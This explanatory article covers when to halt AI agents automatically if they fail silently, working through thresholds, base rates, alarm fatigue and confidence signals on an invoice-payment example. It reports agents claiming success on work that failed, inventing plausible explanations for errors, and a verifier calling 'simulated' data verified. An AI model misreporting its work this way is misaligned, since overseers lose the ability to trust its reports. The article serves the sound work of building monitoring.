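# When to stop an AI agent automatically if its failures raise no errors

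## What is a failure without an error, and what is a halt trigger?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing and using software tools, such as a database search or a payment service. Companies let agents work for long stretches with nobody watching each step, so they need an automatic rule for stopping them. The old, simple rule for crashes is that a program stops when it meets an error code or an exception (the signal software raises when an operation cannot continue), and someone investigates. But an agent can also finish its work and report success when the result is wrong and its logs show no errors. Stopping rules for that case have to rely on indirect evidence, and a rule loose enough to catch many bad runs will usually stop some good ones too.

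Anthropic's 2024 developer guide, *Building effective agents*, describes agents as typically language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment. The model reads the task and a list of available tools, then writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch purchase order 4471". The harness, the ordinary code around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations. That limit stops an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but it doesn't stop one that makes six wrong calls and then finishes, because the run ends well before reaching the maximum.

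A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to final answer (papers also call it a trajectory or an episode). A pipeline is a chain of agent and software steps that handles many runs, with each step using the output of the one before. In an invented example, a company's pipeline reads 10,000 supplier invoices a day, matches each to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and posts the payment. Each invoice is one run.

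The company could monitor this pipeline as it would a website. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, recommends prioritizing four measurements: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). It counts a response with the wrong content as an error even if the response carries HTTP 200, the web's success code, but says only end-to-end tests can detect such errors. Telemetry built for agents can also miss them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for what agent software should log, requires an error field only if the operation ended in an error, and the sample values include "timeout" and "500". Other fields record the model's name, the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed and the reason it stopped writing. These fields would all have normal values for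 a payment to the wrong supplier.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call failures that set off alarms "loud" and the others "silent". They found a silent one in a gateway, a program that passes requests on to model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the first process's turn. Every request returned HTTP 200, and latency and error rates stayed normal. They noticed only because their benchmark of how well a model kept up its persona showed an unexplained drop in scores under heavy load. They conclude that the most severe failures in such software are silent. Only two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent, so this conclusion rests less on any count than on the mechanism, which is that alarms lead people to repair loud failures while silent ones remain.

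For agents, then, a silent failure is a run that misses its goal but raises no exception, error code or timeout.

### Four kinds of silent failure

An agent sends a payment order, the bank's interface returns "accepted for processing", and the agent closes the run with "invoice paid". An hour later the bank rejects the order because the account number is out of date. This is a false success, meaning the agent reports that the task is done but the system of record shows it is not. The system of record is the database or service whose state determines whether the work was done, which here is the ledger. Developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that report completion even when their output fails compilation or validation checks.

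An omission leaves less evidence. Suppose an invoice has fourteen lines on two pages, and the agent reads only the first page and posts nine lines. Every step it ran was correct, and the log contains nothing about the five missing lines. If the agent then reports the whole invoice as paid, the run is also a false success. An omission may also start outside the agent. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible mistakes to public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. When asked for more records per page than they allow, 6 of 14 APIs returned fewer than requested, with HTTP 200 and no error.

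An agent can also submit wrong content in a valid form. For example, it might post 18,400 euros instead of 1,840, or pay the wrong one of two suppliers called Northgate. The amount is a number and the supplier exists, so every format check passes. Dip and colleagues found that APIs can produce such errors too. When given a slightly wrong filter name, 10 of 15 APIs ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. Counting shortened pages and dropped typos as well, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. Tests can also miss this kind of failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 logged runs from seven agent frameworks, centred on code that passes its unit tests but falls short on security. Both of its datasets focus on security, so its rate of about one in six isn't a general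 rate of silent failure.

In the remaining kind of failure, an error does occur, but the model replaces it with a plausible explanation. For example, the purchase-order database is down, and a connecting program passes the agent the words "service unavailable" as if they were the contents of a record. The agent has to explain how the invoice matches, so it writes that the supplier has no purchase order and that the amount qualifies as a small unplanned expense, and this explanation goes into the ledger.

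### Eight weeks in one production system

Something very similar happened in a personal-assistant system that has run continuously in production since March 2026. One developer built and runs it with an AI collaborator. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, eight model providers, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Over eight weeks the developer documented 22 silent failures and traced each to its cause.

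In the most striking case, a nightly job was collecting themes from some 290 notes. A malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned error 400. A logging function then wrote the error message into the channel that the next program read as data, so the store of "notes" filled up with lines about bad JSON (a data format). The model that looked for connections among the notes produced a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every component had worked as designed. The developer fixed the problem by changing a few characters to send the diagnostics to a different output channel, and calls such failures "fail-plausible".

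The developer sorted the incidents into five classes, one of which is this kind of fabrication. Three others cover quirks of the operating environment, design assumptions that did not match how the parts behaved, and errors that some layer suppressed or stripped of detail until the alert contained nothing a person could use. The largest class, with eight incidents, covers operational steps that nobody took and diagnostic tools that could not detect the problem. One job was finished, tested and deployed but never ran because nobody had added the line that schedules it, and since it never started, it wrote no log. A backup failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system silently denied the diagnostic tools access and their empty output looked like a sign that nothing was wrong.

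A person found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The tests kept passing during most of the failures. The developer reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them, but that checks added afterwards would prevent 13 from recurring.

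These figures come from one builder and describe one system. The builder and the AI collaborator decided what counted as an incident, assigned the classes and graded the defences, with no independent reader. An unusually attentive owner could explain the 70%. Unit tests did poorly partly because a bug that a test catches never becomes a silent incident, and any failure still silent after eight weeks is missing from the list. The mechanisms probably carry over to other systems better than the percentages do. The remedy clearly does not carry over, because it relies on a person reading a nightly digest, and nobody will read 10,000 invoices a day.

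### The parts of a halt trigger

A halt trigger is a rule that stops a run or a pipeline when a signal crosses a threshold. For the invoices, a trigger might hold a payment and put it in a clerk's queue if the invoice total differs from the purchase order by more than 2%. The difference between the totals is the signal, 2% is the threshold, the single invoice is the scope, and holding the payment for the clerk is the action.

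Much of the research concerns the signal. A confidence gap is a difference between confidence readings that may indicate whether the output is correct, such as how much more confident the model is in its first candidate supplier than in its second. A completeness ratio is the amount of work found done divided by the amount that should have been done, so nine lines posted out of fourteen gives 0.64. A verifier is anything that checks an agent's output (a test, a rule, a database query, another model, a person), and the signal is its disagreement with the agent. An anomaly score measures how much a run differs from runs known to be normal, for instance when an invoice takes forty tool calls and most take eight.

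The threshold is the signal level that triggers a halt. Lowering the price tolerance from 2% to 0.5% would catch more wrong matches, but also more invoices where someone rounded the freight charge.

Scope is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has checks called guardrails, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. A company that checked only the final output of its invoice chain would be checking after the payment had gone out. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails* adds that input checks run alongside the model by default, so the agent may already have used tools when a check fires. Scope can also be wider than a single run. In ordinary software, for example, a circuit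 breaker cuts off all calls to a failing service.

When a guardrail check fails, it trips a "tripwire", and the program running the agent throws an error and halts. A failure that would otherwise have raised no error now raises one. The toolkit can also take milder actions, such as rejecting a single tool call with a message, or pausing the run until a person approves the step and then resuming it from the saved state.

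An experiment by Dip and colleagues shows how much the choice of action matters. They gave seven open models counting tasks on a catalogue whose server sometimes returned wrong totals with HTTP 200. With no protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. A check that sent extra queries and tested whether the totals added up could expose the fault, but when the agent received the result only as a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 when nothing was wrong to 0.43 after a warning, and two in five of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. When the harness withheld the suspect number instead, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. Most of those runs ended with the agent saying it could not determine the count, so the halt prevented a wrong answer but did not supply the right one.

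### Counting a trigger's mistakes

A trigger can be wrong in two ways. A false halt stops a run that would have succeeded. A missed failure lets a failing run continue or deliver its output. Suppose that 200 of the day's 10,000 invoices are going wrong and that a trigger sorts them like this:

| | Failing runs | Good runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger stops the run | 160 | 490 (false halts) | 650 |
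| Trigger lets it continue | 40 (missed failures) | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| All runs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base failure rate is the share of all runs that fail, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of failing runs that the trigger catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-halt rate is the share of good runs that it stops, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Papers call this the false-positive or false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were really failing, here 160 of 650, or about 25%. The clerk reviewing the held invoices would therefore find about three in four to be fine. Google warns that when alerts come too often, staff skim or ignore them, sometimes including real ones.

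Accuracy, the share of all runs that the trigger classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. The trigger in the table is 94.7% accurate, but one that never fired would be 98% accurate. Google also warns in its reference material for developers that if a class makes up 1% of cases, a model that always predicts its absence is 99% accurate but useless.

These figures hold for one threshold. To compare signals across thresholds, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random failing run gets a more suspect score than a random good one. Pairing each of the table's 200 failing invoices with each of its 9,800 good ones gives 1.96 million pairs. If the failing invoice has the higher score in 90% of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.0. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, because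 it averages over all the invoices. A company that can tolerate only a handful of false halts cares about the few most suspect ones.

False halts are also hard to count in live use, because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends responding to early warnings with an intervention, such as demanding stronger evidence, rather than an automatic stop, because some runs recovered after a warning. Its data come from a single agent set-up on one set of benchmark questions.

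### Evidence that was already in the run

Well before a failing run ends, it often contains evidence that could serve as a signal. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and pass each other messages. Claude, a language model, read each log in full under a written protocol. It marked the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure and noted whether anything in the log before the failure contradicted that fault.

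In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message that contradicted the error appeared in the log before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged some deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully repaired the damage. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next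 action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

The study also found errors that were raised but then hidden by the software. A text scan of all 58 runs of one system found 26 in which a provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

All the figures except those from that scan depend on Claude's reading, and no human has yet checked a sample of the records. In runs where humans had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude's choice fell within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, where no mistake could do anything as serious as posting a payment. The larger gap for halting is that every run in the sample had failed. A reader who knows that a run went wrong will look for the contradiction and often find it, and nobody counted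 the contradictions in runs that went right, so the study fills in only the left-hand column of the table. A trigger that fired on every such contradiction might reach a recall of 72%, but its false-halt rate could be almost anything.

Dip and colleagues measured both columns for one narrow kind of fault. A judge, a second model that rates results, was given the outcome of the extra queries and flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones. When the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged, 6.1% of answers to faulty runs were wrong, compared with 70.8% when the judge didn't have the queries. At the same rates, a judge on the invoice pipeline would catch about 165 of the day's 200 failures but also stop about 1,360 good payments. Is such a flag good enough evidence to act on without asking anyone, and if not, what would be?

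## How likely must failure be before stopping is worth the cost?

Stopping a flagged run is worthwhile if the harm it will probably prevent outweighs the cost it will probably cause. Let p be the probability that the run is failing, given the signal. Let L be the harm that stopping now averts if the run is failing, and let C be the cost of stopping it if it is good. Letting the run continue has an expected loss of p × L, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

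p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently **p > C/(C + L)**.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company €200 on average after recoveries, and holding an invoice for a clerk to check costs €20. Stopping a good run wastes €20, so C is 20. Stopping a failing run saves €200 minus the €20 for the clerk, so L is 180. The threshold is 20/200, or 10%, which means the company should hold an invoice even if it is 85% likely to be right. A 50% threshold would make sense only if L and C were equal.

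*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives a rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. Chow's reject cost applies to every rejected input, whether or not the answer would have been right. For the invoice, the expected loss is 200p and the reject cost is 20, so the threshold is again 10%. The two versions agree as long as L is net of the clerk's time.

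The threshold can vary by invoice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a reject cost that depends on the input, and the harm from an error can vary in the same way. If holding an invoice costs €20, a halt is justified when the probability of failure is more than 50% for a mistake that would cost €40, but more than 0.1% for one that would cost €20,000. With a single threshold, the system would hold too many small invoices and too few large ones.

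### Only avoidable harm counts

L usually shrinks as a run goes on. Before the agent sends the payment order, a halt can avert the whole €200 loss. Suppose the bank accepts cancellation requests for an hour afterwards, and one in four succeeds. A halt during that hour averts €50 on average, so the threshold rises to 20/50, or 40%. Once the payment can no longer be cancelled, a halt can't avert any of the €200 loss. Even certainty that the payment was wrong is then no reason to stop the run, unless the run could do more harm, for example by paying a second time. The company still has to correct its ledger and ask for the money back, but stopping the agent doesn't help with either.

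Other safeguards also reduce L. If the company recovers half of its losses by comparing its ledger with suppliers' statements every month, stopping the run averts only the other half. A company that uses the full loss as L will set the threshold too low.

### From one invoice to 10,000

Often a company has no estimate of p for each run. It has a trigger that fires or stays quiet, and has to decide whether to use it at all. Let b be the base failure rate, r the recall and f the false-halt rate. Averaged over all runs, the trigger saves b × r × L per run and wastes (1 − b) × f × C. It pays when

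**L/C > (1 − b)f / (br)**.

The right-hand side is the number of good runs stopped for each failing run caught. The formula is the single-run rule with the trigger's precision in place of p.

For realistic values of r and f, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that their detector of unusual behaviour had a recall of about 63% at a false-halt rate of 10%, and 57.6% at 5%. On 10,000 invoices a day, those rates would give:

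| Base failure rate | False-halt rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Good runs stopped | Precision | Break-even L/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 315 | 185 | 950 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 288 | 212 | 475 | 38% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 63 | 37 | 990 | 6% | 15.7 |
| 1% | 5% | 58 | 42 | 495 | 10% | 8.6 |

With L at €180 and C at €20, L/C is 9. If 5% of invoices fail, the looser setting saves €56,700 a day and wastes €19,000. If only 1% fail, it saves €11,340 and wastes €19,800. The detector is the same in both cases, so a trigger that used to save a company money may lose money after the company upgrades to a more reliable agent.

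A trigger that passes the break-even test is better than none, but its threshold may still be in the wrong place. At a 5% base failure rate, raising the false-halt rate from 5% to 10% catches 27 more failures but stops 475 more good runs, or about 18 for each extra failure caught. With L/C at 9, catching a failure is worth stopping at most 9 good runs. Both settings pass the test, but the stricter one nets €42,340 a day and the looser one €37,700.

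Naagarajan and Streif measured these rates on only 165 runs, of which 144 failed and 21 succeeded, so the 10% false-halt rate is based on about two of the successful runs. The true rate could easily be 3% or 25%, which would put the break-even in the table's first row at 0.9 or 7.5 instead of 3. Precision was 98% because so many of the test runs failed. The researchers warn that no real deployment would match this, and calculate that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review.

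### Axelsson's base-rate argument

People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this idea to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The paper's example is a site that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

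Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. The site then gets two real alarms and one false alarm a day, so 66% of alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms are real. But if it catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, which still sounds very accurate, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real. Changes in recall make much less difference than changes in the false alarm rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists this constraint among the main causes of alert fatigue.

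The argument is weaker for agents, because they fail far more often than intruders break in. Axelsson remarked that a site where 30% of activity was intrusive would have a serious problem, but agents often fail at that rate on hard tasks. When the trigger fires, the odds of failure are multiplied by r/f, which is 6.3 in the table's first row. At a base failure rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 1:3. At 1%, they rise from 1:99 to about 1:16.

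A company could also wait for more evidence before stopping the agent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Suppose the pipeline halts only when a second signal, as good as the first and independent of it, also fires. At a 5% base failure rate, the odds that a halted run is a failure are about 2 to 1, with 198 failures caught and 95 good runs stopped. However, recall drops to 40%, and the payment must be held during the wait. The real gain would be smaller if both signals were computed from the same log, because they are then unlikely to be independent.

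### What a false halt costs

The €20 for holding a good invoice has to cover several things. If the clerk cannot resume the run, the company loses the agent's work and pays for it again. The supplier waits for the money, and the company may miss a discount for early payment. At six minutes each, the 1,265 held invoices in the first row of the table would take about 126 hours a day to review, the work of 16 full-time clerks. A halt can also leave changes half finished. If the agent has marked a purchase order as used but hasn't yet posted the payment, a fresh run may treat the invoice as already paid.

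Interrupting an agent can lower its success rate even if it carries on afterwards. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure while an agent worked. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input. Although the predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% on questions that require combining several facts. GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70%.

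They divide the effect into a recovery rate (the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues) and a disruption rate (the share of good runs that it spoils). Intervention raises the success rate only if the base failure rate exceeds disruption/(recovery + disruption). This has the same form as C/(C + L), with measured rates in place of costs. They suggest estimating both rates from a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of good ones, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a benefit, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best setting raised success by 2.8 percentage points. Only about one pilot task in nine succeeded without help, so the 56% is estimated from few runs. Holding an invoice for a clerk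 who can release it unchanged would spoil far fewer good runs, but a trigger that sends the agent back to try again needs this test first.

### Do people stop heeding alarms?

Axelsson expected a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm, but he knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Hospitals have since measured the problem in more detail. Drew, Harris and colleagues (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014) recorded the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients, and nurse scientists annotated 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms. *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2015) reports that 88.8% of these were false, which is a precision of about 11%, close to the last row of the table.

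Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them of tests and vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. The study compared clinicians without running an experiment, but it suggests that receiving many alerts at once, or repeated ones, reduces acceptance more than long exposure does.

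Ignoring an alarm is also sometimes good judgement. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes a study of 551 hours of video of 38 nurses. They took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when the alarm called for action. But a clerk who sees only "held for review" has much less information than a nurse who knows the patient.

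Studies disagree about whether false tornado warnings do harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's share of false warnings increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. The death counts are probably the stronger evidence, since the surveys relied on what people remembered doing.

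For AI agents, the closest evidence concerns people who approve agents' work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers of agent-written code through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers may have approved more because the agents' code improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. The paper concludes that too many uninformative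 prompts drive users to allow everything.

Fatigue does harm mainly by lowering recall. If a tired clerk releases half of the wrong invoices the trigger holds, catches fall from 315 to about 158, and the break-even L/C rises from 3 to 6. None of these studies gives this release rate for invoice clerks, but a company could measure its own by slipping known bad invoices into the queue.

### If nobody knows the costs

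Few companies know what a wrong payment costs them on average, and even fewer know the cost of a false halt. But the decision depends only on the ratio L/C, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough. Suppose the estimate of €180 for L could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so that the true figure lies between €60 and €540. At a 5% base failure rate and a 10% false-halt rate, the trigger's daily result would range from a loss of €100 to a gain of €151,100, so using it is a safe choice. At a 1% base failure rate, the result would range from a loss of €16,020 to a gain of €14,220, so the estimate is too rough to show whether the trigger is worth using.

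A threefold error in L/C cannot reverse the decision if the estimate is more than three times the break-even ratio or less than a third of it. At a 5% base failure rate, that means above about 9 or below about 1. If L and C are each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, L/C is off by a factor of nine, and the estimate must be above 27 or below about a third to rule out a reversal. An unrecoverable payment of €5,000 has an L/C of 249, far above 27.

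An error in the base failure rate can matter more than an error in either cost, since a drop from 5% to 1% raises the break-even fivefold. The rate is also easier to measure than the costs. If someone checks 400 randomly chosen invoices against the ledger, about 20 will be wrong at a 5% rate and about four at 1%.

A company can also set a threshold without naming any costs. It might allow at most 1% of the payments it sends to be wrong and hold as few invoices as that limit permits. Or it might decide how many invoices its clerks can review and minimise the error rate among the rest. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cut-off. Either limit still implies a judgement about costs. A company that chooses the stricter setting in the table, when loosening it would catch one more failure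 for every 17 or 18 more good runs stopped, is acting as if L/C were below about 18.

All these rules assume that p, or at least the ranking of runs by risk, is right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which for invoices might mean a stricter one for foreign currencies if the agent is overconfident about them. This gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same reject rate when they tested it on identifying crops in aerial and radar images of farmland. But they tuned the thresholds on the same images they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds.

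Errors in p can easily be large enough to change the decision. Suppose the agent rates each invoice in a group as 95% likely to be right, and the company holds any invoice with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The company pays them all. If only 80% are actually right, the chance of error is 20%, and the company should have held them all.

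## Can the agent's own confidence justify a halt?

The easiest way to estimate p is to have the harness ask the agent how likely its answer is to be right. A company could then hold every invoice on which the agent reports doubt or its confidence shows a suspicious gap, although "confidence gap" can mean three different things.

A confidence gap can mean the agent's confidence in its first answer minus its confidence in its second. If the agent gives 55% to one supplier and 40% to another, the gap is 15 points, and the choice was close. It can also mean overconfidence, which is stated confidence minus the actual success rate. An agent that rates its invoices 95% likely to be right, when only 80% are, is overconfident by 15 points. Nobody can compute overconfidence for a single invoice, which is either right or wrong, so it can't trigger a halt, but the company can use it to decide how far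 to move its threshold. A third meaning is the change in confidence during a run, such as a fall from 75% in the middle to 60% at the end.

### How to read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model in the prompt to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Researchers call this verbal or verbalized confidence. It works with any model and uses a few extra tokens.

Confidence can also be estimated from token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the three tokens of a supplier's name had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their geometric mean is 0.71. Perplexity, a common summary of these probabilities, is the inverse of that mean, here 1.4, and a higher value indicates more uncertainty. Some providers withhold token probabilities. The probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty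 about wording, because a model may split probability between "Northgate Ltd" and "Northgate Limited" even when it assigns little to any other supplier.

A third approach is to repeat the question and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare the answers by meaning, so differences in wording alone don't count as disagreement. Their method samples several answers to one question, ten in the main experiments, varying only the random seed. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. If token probabilities are unavailable, it uses each group's share of the answers instead. The semantic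 entropy is −Σ q ln q, summed over the groups, where q is a group's probability.

Suppose an agent reads an invoice ten times and gets Northgate Ltd seven times, Northgate Supplies twice and Norgate once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The most common answer leads the second by 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. An even split between two suppliers has a lower entropy, 0.69, which suggests more confidence, but its lead is zero, which suggests less. The lead seems the better guide for picking one supplier, since an evenly split agent can do no better than choose between the two at random.

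Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on exact wordings. These tests used single answers written without tools. An agent's run is longer and costs more to repeat. If the task includes paying a supplier, comparing ten runs would require the harness to block the payment in nine of them.

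### Good at the end, poor halfway

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such signals predict failure at each stage of a long run. It tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Each had a tool for searching the web and another for reading pages. The 646 questions came from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find online; BrowseComp-zh, its Chinese counterpart; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, for nearly 26,000 runs in total, and stated its confidence at every step.

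At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The other confidence measures mostly did worse, even at the end of a run. Final-step perplexity scored between 0.48, which is no better than guessing, and 0.85. For the two models where agreement among the eight runs was also measured, the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up scored 0.78 to 0.80, while stated confidence from a single run scored 0.74 to 0.92. Semantic entropy beat stated confidence only on Humanity's Last Exam. On these tasks, repeating a run eight times usually gave a weaker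 signal than asking for the agent's confidence once.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked mid-run how likely the next tool call was to find relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Because a run can easily fail even after a good search, they also tried two prompts about the final answer, one of them in a separate call to the model. They tested these prompts with only one model, on two benchmarks, and confidence again predicted success poorly early in the run and much better at the end.

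### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and 55% when it combined the two clues. The combined search led to the page on Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and confidence rose to 85%, 90% and then 95%. A rule that stopped the run when confidence fell below 60% would have halted it one step before the agent opened that page.

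To find switches in approach, the researchers searched the logs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions could cause both more switching and worse predictions, so the researchers split one model's BrowseComp questions by difficulty. The pattern held in each group. On the hard questions, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

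This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. A live monitor can't use the pattern directly, because nobody knows during a run whether the latest switch will be the last.

Final confidence was also 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run in correct runs, and 6 points lower in wrong ones. A late fall in confidence might therefore work as a trigger for a halt, but these are group averages, and the researchers did not test how well the change distinguishes individual correct runs from wrong ones.

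In programming, a fall in confidence may be a poor predictor of failure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. At three points in each run, a second copy of the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell during 97% of runs, by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed. A rule that halted the agent when confidence fell would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

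Li and colleagues found a stronger mid-run signal on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. AUROC for three models was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through a run and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Their explanation is that commands change files, so early mistakes persist, whereas an abandoned web search leaves nothing behind. Agents also switched paths less often, about twice per run. An invoice pipeline changes records too, so it might be closer to the command-line tasks than to web search. But Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks also involved changing files, and halfway AUROC on those was only 0.51 to 0.64.

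Other evidence may work better than the agent's stated confidence early in a run. When another model checked one agent's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches, it reached an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through the runs, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. Probes that read a model's internal activations are another option.

### What the same trigger would do to invoices

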